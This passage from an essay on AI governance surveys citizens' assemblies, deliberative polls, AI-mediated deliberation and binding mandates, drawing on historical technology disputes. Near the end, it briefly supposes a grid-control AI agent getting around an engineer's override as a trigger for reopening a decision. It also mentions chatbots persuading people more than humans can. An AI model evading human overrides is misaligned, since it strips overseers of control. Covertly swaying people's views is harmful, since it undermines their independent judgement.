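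All three methods found more opposition than support, so the open meetings got the direction right, but they greatly exaggerated the strength of the opposition. If the 37,000 questionnaires had come from a random sample, the margin of error would have been half a percentage point, compared with 11 points for the 77 recruits. But the government learned something about undecided people from the recruits that it could not have learned from the questionnaires.

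Open meetings are still useful for finding arguments and for learning how strongly opponents feel. Jillian Youngblood, the director of Civic Genius, complains in The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026) that these meetings attract "professional citizens" and people who are angry about something, while working families stay away. A public meeting about AI would probably attract software developers, illustrators who have lost work to image generators, and people who live beside a planned data centre. They all deserve a hearing, but a council could not learn what the county thinks from a show of hands among them.

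### Three weekends in Snohomish County

The Snohomish assembly began on 2 May 2026. Over the first weekend, members heard from academics, a law professor, people from AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway. They also studied a list of AI tools the county already used, including Microsoft Copilot, cameras that read licence plates, and a program that suggests questions to emergency call takers. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that some members were surprised, and that one asked why they were there if the county was already using AI.

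In the second weekend, they discussed proposals in pairs, at small tables and in the full group, and stuck notes on one another's drafts. They also acted out scenes, including one where a caller reports a heart attack to an AI operator that fails to treat it as an emergency. One group proposed that the county stop using any system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time, while others preferred 5%. The right threshold surely depends on what the system is used for, such as sorting emails or handling emergencies.

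The members voted anonymously on 7 June, or possibly over that whole weekend, and a proposal needed 80% support. Thirty-five passed. The only unanimous proposal was that the county should use AI only if it is the best solution after considering the scale of the problem. Others would require the county to have an employee check any algorithmic result that harms a resident, notify residents whenever they are dealing with an AI system, and have a board of experts, residents and staff oversee its AI.

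A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace a whole department or type of job, got 79% of the vote. If all 29 people voted, 23 supported it, and it would have passed with one more vote. The report still included it under the label "broad support", along with other proposals that got more than half the votes. This was sensible, since 23 and 24 votes are practically the same result.

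Youngblood noticed that different tables had come up with similar ideas and took this as a sign that the ideas would have broad appeal. The overlap could also have arisen because all the tables had heard the same speakers and read the same material. Running two assemblies with different speakers would be a better test.

Some members changed their minds. A software engineer who arrived thinking mainly about efficiency began to give more weight to social effects, and a woman who had hoped to stop the county using AI came to see its value for translation. A reporter happened to quote these two people, so their examples show little more than that opinions can move in both directions.

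Five foundations paid for the project. The 29 participants who finished received $500 each, or $14,500 in all. That was probably a small part of the total cost, since Civic Genius also had to pay for the mailing, the facilitators and months of preparation.

The members' report went to the county council on 8 July, as Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* also notes. The Herald had described a plan for the council to hold public hearings and then explain which proposals it would adopt or reject, and why. No ordinance seems to have followed yet. Even so, the assembly gave the council more specific proposals than most polls could, because a councillor can turn "tell residents when they are talking to a machine" into a rule within a few days.

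### Stanford's deliberative polls

The Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University runs deliberative polls, in which a representative sample answers a questionnaire, reads a briefing, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. James Fishkin, the lab's director, developed the method in the late 1980s, and organisers have used it in more than 50 countries, according to Democracy Technologies. Because participants do not write recommendations, it is practical to include hundreds of people, often online, but they can only choose among the answers the questionnaire offers.

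Meta has worked with the lab on several of these polls, which it calls Community Forums. One, on AI chatbots, had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) found that some opinions changed substantially after the discussions. This suggests that an ordinary poll would have recorded some views that people were ready to give up after a few conversations, though it does not show that their later views were wiser.

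In November 2025, the lab held a forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part as partners. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to risky uses if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. They also preferred agents to ask about their cultural norms instead of guessing. If about half of the sample came from each country, the margin of error for each is about six points, so small differences between Americans and Indians could be due to chance.

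*A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll on AI regulation that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab had run across the United States the month before. It had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, and its main subject was Colorado's new law on AI in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. As control groups, the lab also questioned 273 other Americans and 67 other Coloradans who did not deliberate. If a scandal about automated hiring had broken that week, participants and control groups might both have become more critical of AI. The researchers could then have subtracted the change in the control groups from the change in the participants to estimate the effect of the discussion. The Colorado results are imprecise, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, because only 52 Coloradans took part.

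Politicians were meanwhile rewriting the Colorado law through a separate process. Jason Schwent, a lawyer at the firm Clark Hill, writes that the governor assembled a working group of industry, civil rights and privacy experts in October 2025, the same month as the poll, and that it met in private. In March 2026 the group agreed unanimously on a plan to rework the law. The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that the plan would require clear notices to consumers and divide liability between the companies that develop a system and those that use it. The poll had covered consumer rights and the duties of both kinds of company, but it is unclear whether anyone in the working group looked at its results.

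### The 2023 experiments at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two AI companies tried in 2023 to let the public influence how their models behave. OpenAI's programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and funded them to build prototypes for collecting people's views. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, a sympathetic critic who advised the programme, complains in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could have supported. There is no public evidence that any of the ten prototypes directly changed a released model.

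Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask about 1,000 Americans which principles an AI model should follow. It then trained a model on the principles they supported and compared it with one trained on principles written by its own staff. The model trained on the public's principles gave less biased answers in some areas. It was a research model, not a product, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's written constitution.

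The public therefore changed a model that people used, by one principle. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with comments from outside experts and the model itself, but without a public process like the one in 2023. Neither company had promised to repeat its experiment or given the participants the power to require it.

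### The Habermas Machine

Moderating thousands of small groups would take thousands of facilitators, so several researchers have tried to get AI to do some of the work. The best-known attempt is the "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, described it in *Science* in 2024.

About five people each write their opinion on a question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system picks the one that would win a vote based on those rankings. The members then write criticisms of that statement, and the system produces a revised one in the same way.

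Members preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms. The researchers got similar results with a group of about 200 people that matched the British population.

These results are encouraging but modest. A 56% share is only slightly more than half, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not trained professionals. The members wrote to a machine and did not talk to one another, so they missed much of what assembly members tend to value. The system also did not check facts, and would presumably have found common ground on a false claim if everyone in the group believed it.

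Agreement can also be shallow. Residents discussing the grid agent might all accept the statement "a human should stay in control of power cuts", but some would mean that an engineer must approve every cut, and others that an engineer should be watching a screen. A facilitator can reveal this disagreement by asking everyone to apply the statement to a particular case, such as a cut that must happen within four seconds. An AI mediator could do the same, but would be unlikely to if its designers had rewarded it only for producing popular statements.

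The difficulties grow when a system summarises thousands of comments that no person will read in full. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, sees benefits in these tools, including translation and plain-language explanations. He notes that Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a land dispute. But he warns that automated summaries tend to lose uncommon views, make people sound more united than they are, and favour the framing of those who speak the majority language. In one example, 10,000 people comment on a transit plan, and 200 of them worry about a particular immigrant neighbourhood. The system files their concern under "community impact", and nobody reading the summary can tell that the specific concern is missing.

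An organiser can check for this with fairly little work by having people read 500 of the 10,000 comments, chosen at random. About ten should mention the neighbourhood, and the readers can ask why the summary does not. Weinberg would also show participants how the system has classified their comments and let them object. He wants independent tests of whether a tool preserves minority views as well as human readers do, and would ban the public use of tools that fail.

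### Landemore's proposal to ask a billion people

Landemore wants to use chatbots on a much larger scale. In an August 2026 essay, she argues that a worldwide series of citizens' assemblies would be the best way to decide what AI is for, but that there may not be time. ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users, and Google's Gemini has more than 900 million, so she proposes that the companies ask their users what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, she discusses an assembly on how fast the technology should advance.

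The consultation would have three tiers. In the first, chatbots would interview people, and AI models would turn the answers into a short draft constitution for AI within months. The draft would keep regional differences visible. In the second, people would deliberate with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct the draft. The third would consist of local and national assemblies, referendums where possible, and a final global assembly that could confirm or replace the earlier texts. If AI develops faster than expected, the world would at least have the first draft.

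The technology for the first tier exists. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages within a week. But collecting more answers does not correct for leaving people out. Suppose a quarter of the world's adults use chatbots, and 60% of them want faster AI development, compared with 40% of everyone else. The true figure for all adults is 45%. A consultation with 100 million users would find 60%, which is 15 points too high, yet its margin of error would be about a hundredth of a point. A random panel of 40 people could be wrong by about as much through bad luck, but its margin of error would show that. GM Nation? over-represented opponents of a technology in the same way that chatbot consultations would over-represent its customers.

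Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but points out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations built on them and corrected the exclusion. In many countries that correction took more than a century, which makes it a poor precedent for a plan whose main attraction is speed. She also acknowledges that the models summarising the answers are not neutral. *The Economist* compared 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's, and sometimes more secular or individualist than those of any society surveyed.

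The conflict of interest is harder to fix. The companies would be asking the public how far the companies' own products should be restricted. They would control the interviewer, which users see the invitation, which answers get a follow-up question, and the models that write the summary. A company could bias the results without falsifying anything. If the interviewer asked "What would make you comfortable with this?" after every objection, many refusals would turn into requests for safeguards. In the Zurich researchers' draft results, AI was several times as successful as people at changing opinions on Reddit, so a chatbot that collects views may also be able to change them.

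Landemore suggests having several companies' models work together, which would leave a record of where the models disagreed. She also suggests asking the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies do not own the process. Both would help, but the companies would share an interest in light regulation, and the UN would become involved only after the companies had written the first draft. It would be safer for an independent body to write the questions, hold the original answers and have people re-interview a random sample of the participants.

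Speed is also a weaker argument for this plan than it seems, because survey firms can question a random sample of a thousand people in each of sixty countries within a few weeks. The result would be more accurate than the opinions of a billion customers. The chatbots' advantage is that they can hold a long conversation with each person at very little cost. Independent researchers could use them to talk with a random sample of people, including some who have never used AI.

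### How a sponsor can tilt the result

The easiest fault to spot is a question that leaves no room for refusal. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* says members would consider how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient". The woman who had come hoping to stop it told KNKX she now understood that this was "completely not an option". Another member complained that facilitators steered people away from the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote their own proposals about these effects, which the organisers eventually agreed to print as an appendix. Youngblood said in defence that the facilitators had to concentrate on what the county controls, which is reasonable for a county with a limited budget and three weekends. The members still found some room to refuse, since their unanimous recommendation would rule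 out AI wherever something else works better.

Company forums are more restrictive. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the two guiding questions: how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. A participant who thought companies should not yet release such agents would have had trouble saying so in answer to either question. Readers should consider this limit when the companies report that the public is open to agents with safeguards.

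Loaded briefings are harder to detect, because every sentence in one can be true. A briefing on medical AI might describe three patients whose lives the AI saved but give its errors only as a percentage. Academics and civil society groups checked the 2025 forum's material for balance. This is good practice, especially if the checkers include someone who wants the technology stopped. Organisers could go further by splitting the group in half, giving each half a briefing by an author with opposing views to the other's, and comparing the answers before the halves meet. If the answers differ a great deal, the result depends on which briefing people read.

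No county employee spoke to the Snohomish assembly, because the county executive wanted to protect the assembly's independence. Several members objected that they could not question the people they were writing rules for, and one of the council's sponsors, Nate Nehring, agreed. It would have been better to let the staff answer questions in public and then leave before the discussion.

Finally, whoever pays may choose the organiser, the speakers and the evaluator. In Snohomish, FIDE North America was to evaluate the process but had also advised on its design, so it would partly be evaluating its own work. Civic Marketplace, a company whose chief executive was one of the speakers, financially supported Barrett and Greene's enthusiastic article about the assembly. Neither fact means that anyone behaved badly, and the members' recommendations did not favour the AI industry. *Let the Public Govern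 AI* (Siu, 2025) argues that voluntary experiments by companies are not enough, although Siu helps to run Stanford's forums with them. A sponsor that wants people to believe the result can pay the whole cost in advance, let an outside body choose the question and the speakers, and agree in writing that the organisers will publish every vote, including those that go against the sponsor.

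## Turning a public judgement into a decision that binds

A sponsor can publish every vote of an assembly and still ignore the result. The members of the Snohomish assembly, for example, could not make the county adopt any of their 35 proposals. A public judgement is binding if those in power have to act on it, and advisory otherwise. The table compares five ways to give public judgements some force.

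| Method | Whom it binds | What backs it up | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local ordinance | Everyone who does the work within the city | Fines and closure | The city council or a higher level of government |
| Referendum | Parliament and government, where the constitution says so | A rejected law cannot take effect | A later law or a second vote |
| Government's promise to follow a panel | The government that made it | Political embarrassment | The same government, or the next one |
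| Parliamentary vote | Everyone in the country | Licences and criminal penalties | A later parliament |
| Purchasing condition | Companies that want government contracts | Loss of the contracts | The government as buyer |

For AI, a purchasing condition chosen by the public is still only a proposal. Governments have used each of the other methods to settle a dispute about a risky technology, at least for a while.

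### Cambridge and recombinant DNA

The scientists' voluntary pause in recombinant DNA research ended after a meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter containment for the more dangerous ones. The cities of Cambridge (in Massachusetts), Berkeley and San Diego then tried to regulate the work at local universities, according to the National Library of Medicine.

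Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory for this research in Cambridge. On 23 June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how well they contained organisms. On the same day, Cambridge's city council held a hearing before an overflowing crowd. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* describes a second hearing on 7 July, at which the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. Time's *Doomsday* reports that Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed to stop their P3 work. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

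The council also wanted a review board. Some people suggested a board of scientists, and others a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. City manager James Sullivan rejected both ideas in his letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). The dispute had begun among scientists, so he thought it would be hard to find experts without preconceived views. He expected the two camps on a mixed board to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members.

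He chose eight residents instead: the city's health commissioner as chair, a businessman and former mayor, a former councillor, a structural engineer, an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, and a member of a neighbourhood committee. Cambridge Day counts seven members, presumably leaving out the commissioner, and notes that none had experience of biological research.

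Sullivan's letter also set the question of whether P3 research in the city might harm public health. The board met twice a week for four months. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* puts the board's work at 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and 25 hours of deliberation, two and a half times as long as the Snohomish assembly. The members unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

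The Cambridge City Council passed its *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by 9–0 on 7 February. Even Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had wanted a ban, voted for it. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that the council's committee had accepted 14 of 17 amendments, including the eight the board recommended.

The ordinance made the NIH guidelines compulsory for all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, whoever paid for them. Laboratories had to train their staff, try to monitor whether the experimental bacteria survived in workers' intestines, and include technicians and an outside resident on their safety committees. A new city committee would review every proposal and visit the laboratories. The ordinance banned experiments that needed more protection than a P3 laboratory and specially weakened bacteria could provide. The fine for a violation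 was $200 a day, a small sum for Harvard, but the health commissioner could also close the laboratory.

The decision delayed the affected experiments by about six months and took about a hundred hours of each member's time. It lasted partly because the council could adapt it. The ordinance had no expiry date, but it followed the NIH guidelines as they changed. If the NIH relaxed the containment for an experiment, the city committee still had to approve it. When companies wanted to manufacture with the technique, the council recalled the review board (McKibben 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). In April 1981 it extended the rules to large-scale commercial work and made the firms pay for enforcement staff (The Harvard Crimson, *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*).

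However, the narrow question left out deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism. George Church, a geneticist who took part in the early research, thinks the debate ignored it completely. An ordinance also applies only within the city. Moving its biologists would have been expensive for Harvard, but a company that disliked a city's rules on AI could train its model in another state.

### Austria's finished power plant

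Austria asked its voters at a much later stage of a project. Construction of a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna, began in 1971, according to Haus der Geschichte Österreich's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*. By 1978 the plant was complete, and helicopters had delivered the fuel.

Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had until then refused to hold a referendum. Bayer explains in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* that Kreisky changed his mind when his Socialist party and the conservative opposition could no longer agree on a joint resolution to start the Zwentendorf plant. A referendum spared the government from deciding alone. The ballot asked whether parliament's bill on the peaceful use of nuclear energy should become law, and mentioned the plant's start-up in brackets, according to Stadtamt Pregarten's *Volksabstimmungen* (2020). Kreisky announced he would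 resign if the voters voted no.

On 5 November 1978, 50.47% voted No on a turnout of 64.1%. The margin was fewer than 30,000 votes, and the No voters made up about a third of the electorate. Kreisky stayed in office and won the next general election.

Kreisky's threat made the result harder to interpret, because some people may have voted against him rather than the plant. PLAGE, an anti-nuclear group, disputes this, citing a 1980 survey of 1,500 Austrians in which 52.5% still opposed the plant even though Kreisky's job no longer depended on the answer. The margin of error was about 2.5 points, so the survey supports the group's view but doesn't quite rule out an even split.

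Parliament banned nuclear power in December 1978 but could have repealed the ban, and the plant's supporters kept trying to open it. The owners maintained the plant for more than six years before they agreed to liquidate the company in March 1985. *After the Referendum*, a page on the plant's website, puts the total cost at 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion. Bayer argues that the dispute ended only after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and that political parties did more than voters or campaigners to create today's consensus against nuclear power. The referendum kept the plant closed long enough for Chernobyl to change the politicians' minds.

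A referendum in 1971 could have stopped the plant before most of the money was spent, but voters would probably have approved it. Bayer cites research showing that in the early 1970s more than half of the people in the region favoured the plant and over 30% were indifferent. The opposition that later defeated it grew during construction. Collingridge's dilemma therefore applies to public opinion as well, because a referendum held early enough to save the money may come before the opposition has formed.

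### A Korean president's promise

Moon Jae-in, South Korea's new president in 2017, had promised voters that he would halt construction of two reactors, Shin Kori 5 and 6. They were already 28.8% complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won, or about $1.4 billion. His government announced in June that it would put the decision to a citizens' panel, and the owner suspended construction in July. World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* gives the expected cost of the three-month pause as 100 billion won ($88 million). Cancelling the project would have meant paying about 1 trillion won in damages, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *A costly decision*.

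A government-appointed committee of nine ran the process. The committee let each side write a chapter of the 70-page briefing and reversed the order of these chapters in half of the copies, according to Participedia, a database of public participation projects. After a month of study, 471 randomly selected citizens met for three days in October. In the official result, 59.5% wanted to resume construction and 40.5% wanted to stop it permanently, but 53.2% wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power in the long run.

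The panel's advice was not legally binding. Moon accepted it within days, even though this broke his campaign promise. In World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*, he thanks the panel for "making the difficult choices on behalf of the people". *Comparative Analysis of Acceptance Factors for Public Deliberation* contrasts the reactor case with one on the Korean island of Jeju, where a panel advised against a for-profit hospital in 2018 and the governor approved it anyway.

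Both sides had complaints about the reactor panel. Some commentators said that stopping work beforehand put pressure on members to vote against the reactors. A writer for The Dissolve argues instead that the industry and the media persuaded members that abandoning the reactors would waste the money already spent. That money should not have mattered, because neither choice would bring it back. But finishing the reactors would cost less than building the same capacity from scratch, so a member could sensibly vote to complete these two and build no more, which is close to what the panel recommended.

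Time was also short. Nine or ten people shared each 60-minute group discussion, about six minutes apiece, and spent part of it drafting a question for the experts. Kim and Yim (2018) found signs in *Compensation to Local Residents* that the last speech mattered too. In the final survey, many members asked for help for people who live near reactors, a subject that had hardly come up before the anti-nuclear side's closing presentation. They do not show that the speech changed anyone's vote, but if a result will be binding, organisers should at least draw lots for who speaks last. Kim and Yim's raw count of 275 votes to 196 comes to 58.4%, so the committee presumably weighted the official figure.

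The decision on the two reactors has lasted. Work resumed in November 2017, and the Supreme Court upheld the construction permit in 2021, as Baek reports in *Final Defeat at the Supreme Court in Lawsuit to Cancel Approval*. Regulators licensed one of the reactors in December 2025, and it achieved its first chain reaction in April 2026, according to Power Magazine's *Saeul 3’s Nine-Year Nuclear Odyssey to Operation* (2026).

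The panel's preference for less nuclear power had less effect. Moon pledged to approve no new reactors, but this did not bind his successors. World Nuclear Association's *South Korea* (2026) reports that construction of two other reactors began in 2025 and 2026, and that in January 2026 the government confirmed plans for two more after surveys showed strong support. In September 2026 a ministry began another three-month public deliberation on nuclear power. The panel's advice on the two reactors required only one decision by a sitting president, while its long-term advice depended on later governments that had not promised to follow it.

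### Britain's vote on mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The child then has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

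When Britain began to debate the treatment, researchers in Newcastle had tested it on eggs and embryos in the laboratory, but no clinic could legally offer it. A 2008 law let ministers permit it through regulations if Parliament agreed. In 2012 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, judged that the treatment would be ethical if it proved safe enough. The fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, then ran workshops, a representative survey, open meetings and a questionnaire. In 2013 it told the government that the public broadly supported the treatment under strict regulation. Expert panels reviewed the safety evidence several times.

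Most responses to the government's 2014 consultation on draft regulations were hostile. The respondents were self-selected, as in GM Nation?, and ministers went ahead. MPs debated the regulations for 90 minutes on 3 February 2015 and approved them by 382 votes to 128, without instructions from their parties. The House of Lords agreed by 280 to 48 three weeks later. Parliament could accept or reject the text but not amend it, so ministers had in effect decided what question it voted on.

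The law allowed two specified techniques, and only for women at significant risk of passing on serious disease. The regulator also had to license each clinic and approve each patient, so clinics could not begin treatment on Parliament's permission alone. The clinic in Newcastle received its licence in 2017. The National Health Service in England set aside about £8 million over five years for treatment and follow-up.

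In July 2025 the Newcastle team published its first clinical results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of 22 women who had the treatment, seven had given birth to eight babies, including twins, and another was pregnant. All eight were healthy at birth. The share of faulty mitochondrial DNA in their blood ranged from undetectable to 16%, well below the level that usually causes disease. A few babies had early medical problems that went away or responded to treatment. These results are good, but the children are too few and too young to establish the treatment's effects in adulthood or in the next generation.

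Parliament therefore had to decide ten years before anyone knew how the first children would fare. The regulations are still in force, perhaps because the permission was narrow and the regulator could learn from each case. The vote also gave a definite answer, whereas nobody had the job of declaring whether there was a "broad societal consensus" on gene editing. Those who thought any inherited change was wrong lost, though the vote did not prove that every objection was mistaken.

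### France and the promise of "no filter"

In April 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised that the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulation. The government asked 150 randomly selected people how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. They met in seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020 and produced 149 proposals, at a cost of more than €5 million. Macron accepted 146 and rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a tax on dividends. A climate law followed in August 2021.

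Counts of how many proposals France adopted differ. Ministers spoke of more than a hundred. The environmental news site Reporterre found in 2021 that the government had taken up about 10% unchanged. Researchers at the London School of Economics later judged that it had carried out about 20% in full and 51% in part.

Much of the difference comes from partial adoption. The convention wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train takes less than four hours. The law set the limit at two and a half hours, so it did not affect flights between Paris and Marseille. A minister can count this proposal as adopted, while a member of the convention can see it as a broken promise. The London figures give about 106 proposals adopted in full or in part, which is consistent with the ministers' claim, and about 30 adopted in full.

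The date of a count also matters, because a measure can appear in a speech, a bill and the law before it has any effect. Some counts start from 149 proposals and others from the 146 that Macron accepted. All of them give a minor labelling rule the same weight as a change that might remove millions of tonnes of emissions. At their last session, the members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

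Macron could have avoided part of this dispute by saying in advance who would decide whether a bill matched a proposal. The members could have written legal text, or a smaller group of them could have met again to approve or reject the government's version. Parliament could still have voted against the bill, but voters would have seen who had weakened each proposal.

### The Democracy Levels scale

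The French dispute was partly about how much power Macron had given away. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale that would make such promises clearer for AI companies and regulators. The idea comes from the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing. The company or regulator decides alone. |
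| L1 | It gives advice when the authority asks for it. |
| L2 | It produces a finished decision, which takes effect unless the authority changes or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance. |
| L3 | It makes a binding decision that the authority cannot veto, as long as the decision is feasible and within its remit. |
| L4 | It makes binding decisions and starts automatically under a stated condition, such as the planned release of a new model. |
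| L5 | It also decides when and how such processes take place, within a system of checks and balances. |

On this scale the Korean panel was at L1, although Moon treated its advice as final. "Without filter" sounded like L3, but for many proposals it turned out to mean L1. Anthropic's 2023 experiment with principles chosen by the public was arguably at L1 too.

An organisation can use different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a company might put the release of a new model at L2 and the rules for training it at L4. They warn against moving up the scale too quickly, because a binding process may commit everyone to a bad decision if its members are badly informed or outsiders can manipulate it. They would therefore also assess the quality of the process, the authority's ability to commit itself and the public's trust.

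L3 is the difficult step for a company, because directors can usually repeal a policy they have adopted. A firmer commitment would need a contract that an outside body can enforce in court, or a charter clause that the directors cannot change alone. Someone must also judge whether a decision is feasible. If the company does this itself, it can call any unwelcome decision infeasible and in practice keep a veto.

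### A council with federal contracts behind it

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the legal scholar Frazier (2026) suggests federal purchasing as another source of leverage. One hundred randomly selected Americans would serve for two years on a People's AI Constitution Council. After a three-month briefing, they would select three "constitutions", the documents that developers use to train a model's values and behaviour. The federal government would then buy AI models only from developers that had trained them on one of the three.

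The members would choose among constitutions written by others. AI companies, research organisations, universities and any member of the public with 100,000 signatures could submit texts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would test how models behave under each one. The three chosen constitutions would stay in force for two years, but the Center could call the council back earlier if new AI capabilities made one of them inadequate. The next council could keep, amend or replace them.

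One practical advantage of the plan is that citizens choose between finished documents, which suits them better than drafting one. Another is that a government can set conditions for its own purchases without regulating every developer. Frazier expects few companies to give up federal contracts and thinks other large customers would come to prefer the same standards.

However, the pressure depends on how much the contracts are worth. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year, including $800 million from the federal government. It could refuse the condition and lose 2% of its revenue. It could also train one model for the government and sell a different one to everyone else, which the plan allows. The government would also need a reliable way to test whether a model follows its constitution, since training on the text does not guarantee that.

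The council would also decide much less than its name suggests, because it could choose how a model should behave but not whether the developer should build a more powerful one or use it internally. Government and industry experts would write the briefing, and companies would probably submit many of the candidate texts. Members would have more power if they could reject every candidate text, especially if federal agencies could not then buy new models until someone submitted a better text.

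### Ballots on data centres

American voters have already made some binding decisions about AI's infrastructure. On 3 November 2026 they voted on 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict data centres, by a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, the data-centre industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

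These ballots worked because towns have long had the power to control what people build on their land. A company needs a site to build a data centre, so a local No vote can stop a particular project. But the votes covered only the buildings, not the models trained in them. If a town rejects a data centre, the company can train the same model 500 kilometres away, and the town's residents can still use it.

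The results are also poor evidence of what the voters think about AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day but fears a higher electricity bill would vote the same way as someone who fears superintelligence. A town that approved a data centre for the tax revenue would not have consented to whatever the company trained there. If enough towns refuse data centres, computing may become scarcer and more expensive, which could slow AI development as a side effect, even though no town had voted on how fast it should go.

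### Terms of a binding mandate

In several of these cases, people later argued about something nobody had settled beforehand. The region considering the hypothetical AI agent for its electricity grid could write the following terms into law before an assembly meets.

| Term | Example for the grid agent |
|---|---|
| Question | May the company run the grid with the agent, may it do so on conditions, or should the region hire more engineers instead? |
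| Scope | Any use on the live grid, including trials |
| Majority | Permission needs 60% of the members' votes, otherwise the agent stays off |
| Commitments before the vote | The company may not close control rooms or sign contracts that assume approval |
| Effect | The result has legal force after 30 days |
| Feasibility | Independent engineers decide whether a condition is technically impossible |
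| Enforcement | The grid regulator can disconnect the agent and fine the company for each day of unauthorised use |
| Expiry | Permission ends after two years unless a new assembly renews it |
| Reopening | A listed event allows an earlier decision |

The voting threshold determines which side has to win more support. Austria's Zwentendorf plant stayed closed, as it would have if opening it had required 55% of the vote, but the same votes would have opened it if 55% had been required to refuse. A region can reasonably demand more support for a step that is hard to reverse, but it has to choose the threshold before anyone knows the result.

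For a frontier AI model, the scope would have to include use inside the company. The mandate should also define what counts as the same model. Otherwise a developer could add new tools or retrain the system and claim that the old permission still applies.

An expiry date is useful only with a rule for what happens next. If the grid agent's permission lapses after two years, switching it off immediately could cause the blackout everyone wanted to avoid. The company would need enough engineers to take over, and the mandate could allow, say, 90 days for the handover. The organisers would have to start recruiting the next assembly at least six months before the permission ends. A refusal should expire too, since a ban based on the agent's faults may make little sense once someone has corrected them. Even then, the agent should stay off until a new assembly has voted.

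The grounds for reopening a decision should be events that an outsider can verify, such as a blackout affecting more than 10,000 homes, a test in which the agent gets around an engineer's override, or the replacement of the underlying model. "Changed circumstances" is too vague, because a company that has lost a vote could always claim them. The list should cover refusals as well as approvals, so that two winters of safe use in a similar region could reopen a refusal. The company, the regulator or 5,000 residents by petition should be able to invoke these grounds. Until the new decision is made, the regulator could suspend the agent or restrict what it does, but nobody could expand what it is allowed to do.

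## Keeping the decision in force under speed, secrecy and competition

A mandate with clear terms can still lose its force if new models arrive faster than anyone can review them, if the facts that would justify reopening a decision are secret, or if a rival who never accepted the decision pulls ahead.

### Assemblies and release dates

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, then released Claude Fable 5 in June, Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 by mid-November. Few public procedures finish within the two or three months that separated these models.

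| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Gap between these Anthropic models | 2–3 months |
| Snohomish County's assembly, first session to report | 67 days |
| Two-stage review under China's rules, for the imagined grid agent | 77 days |
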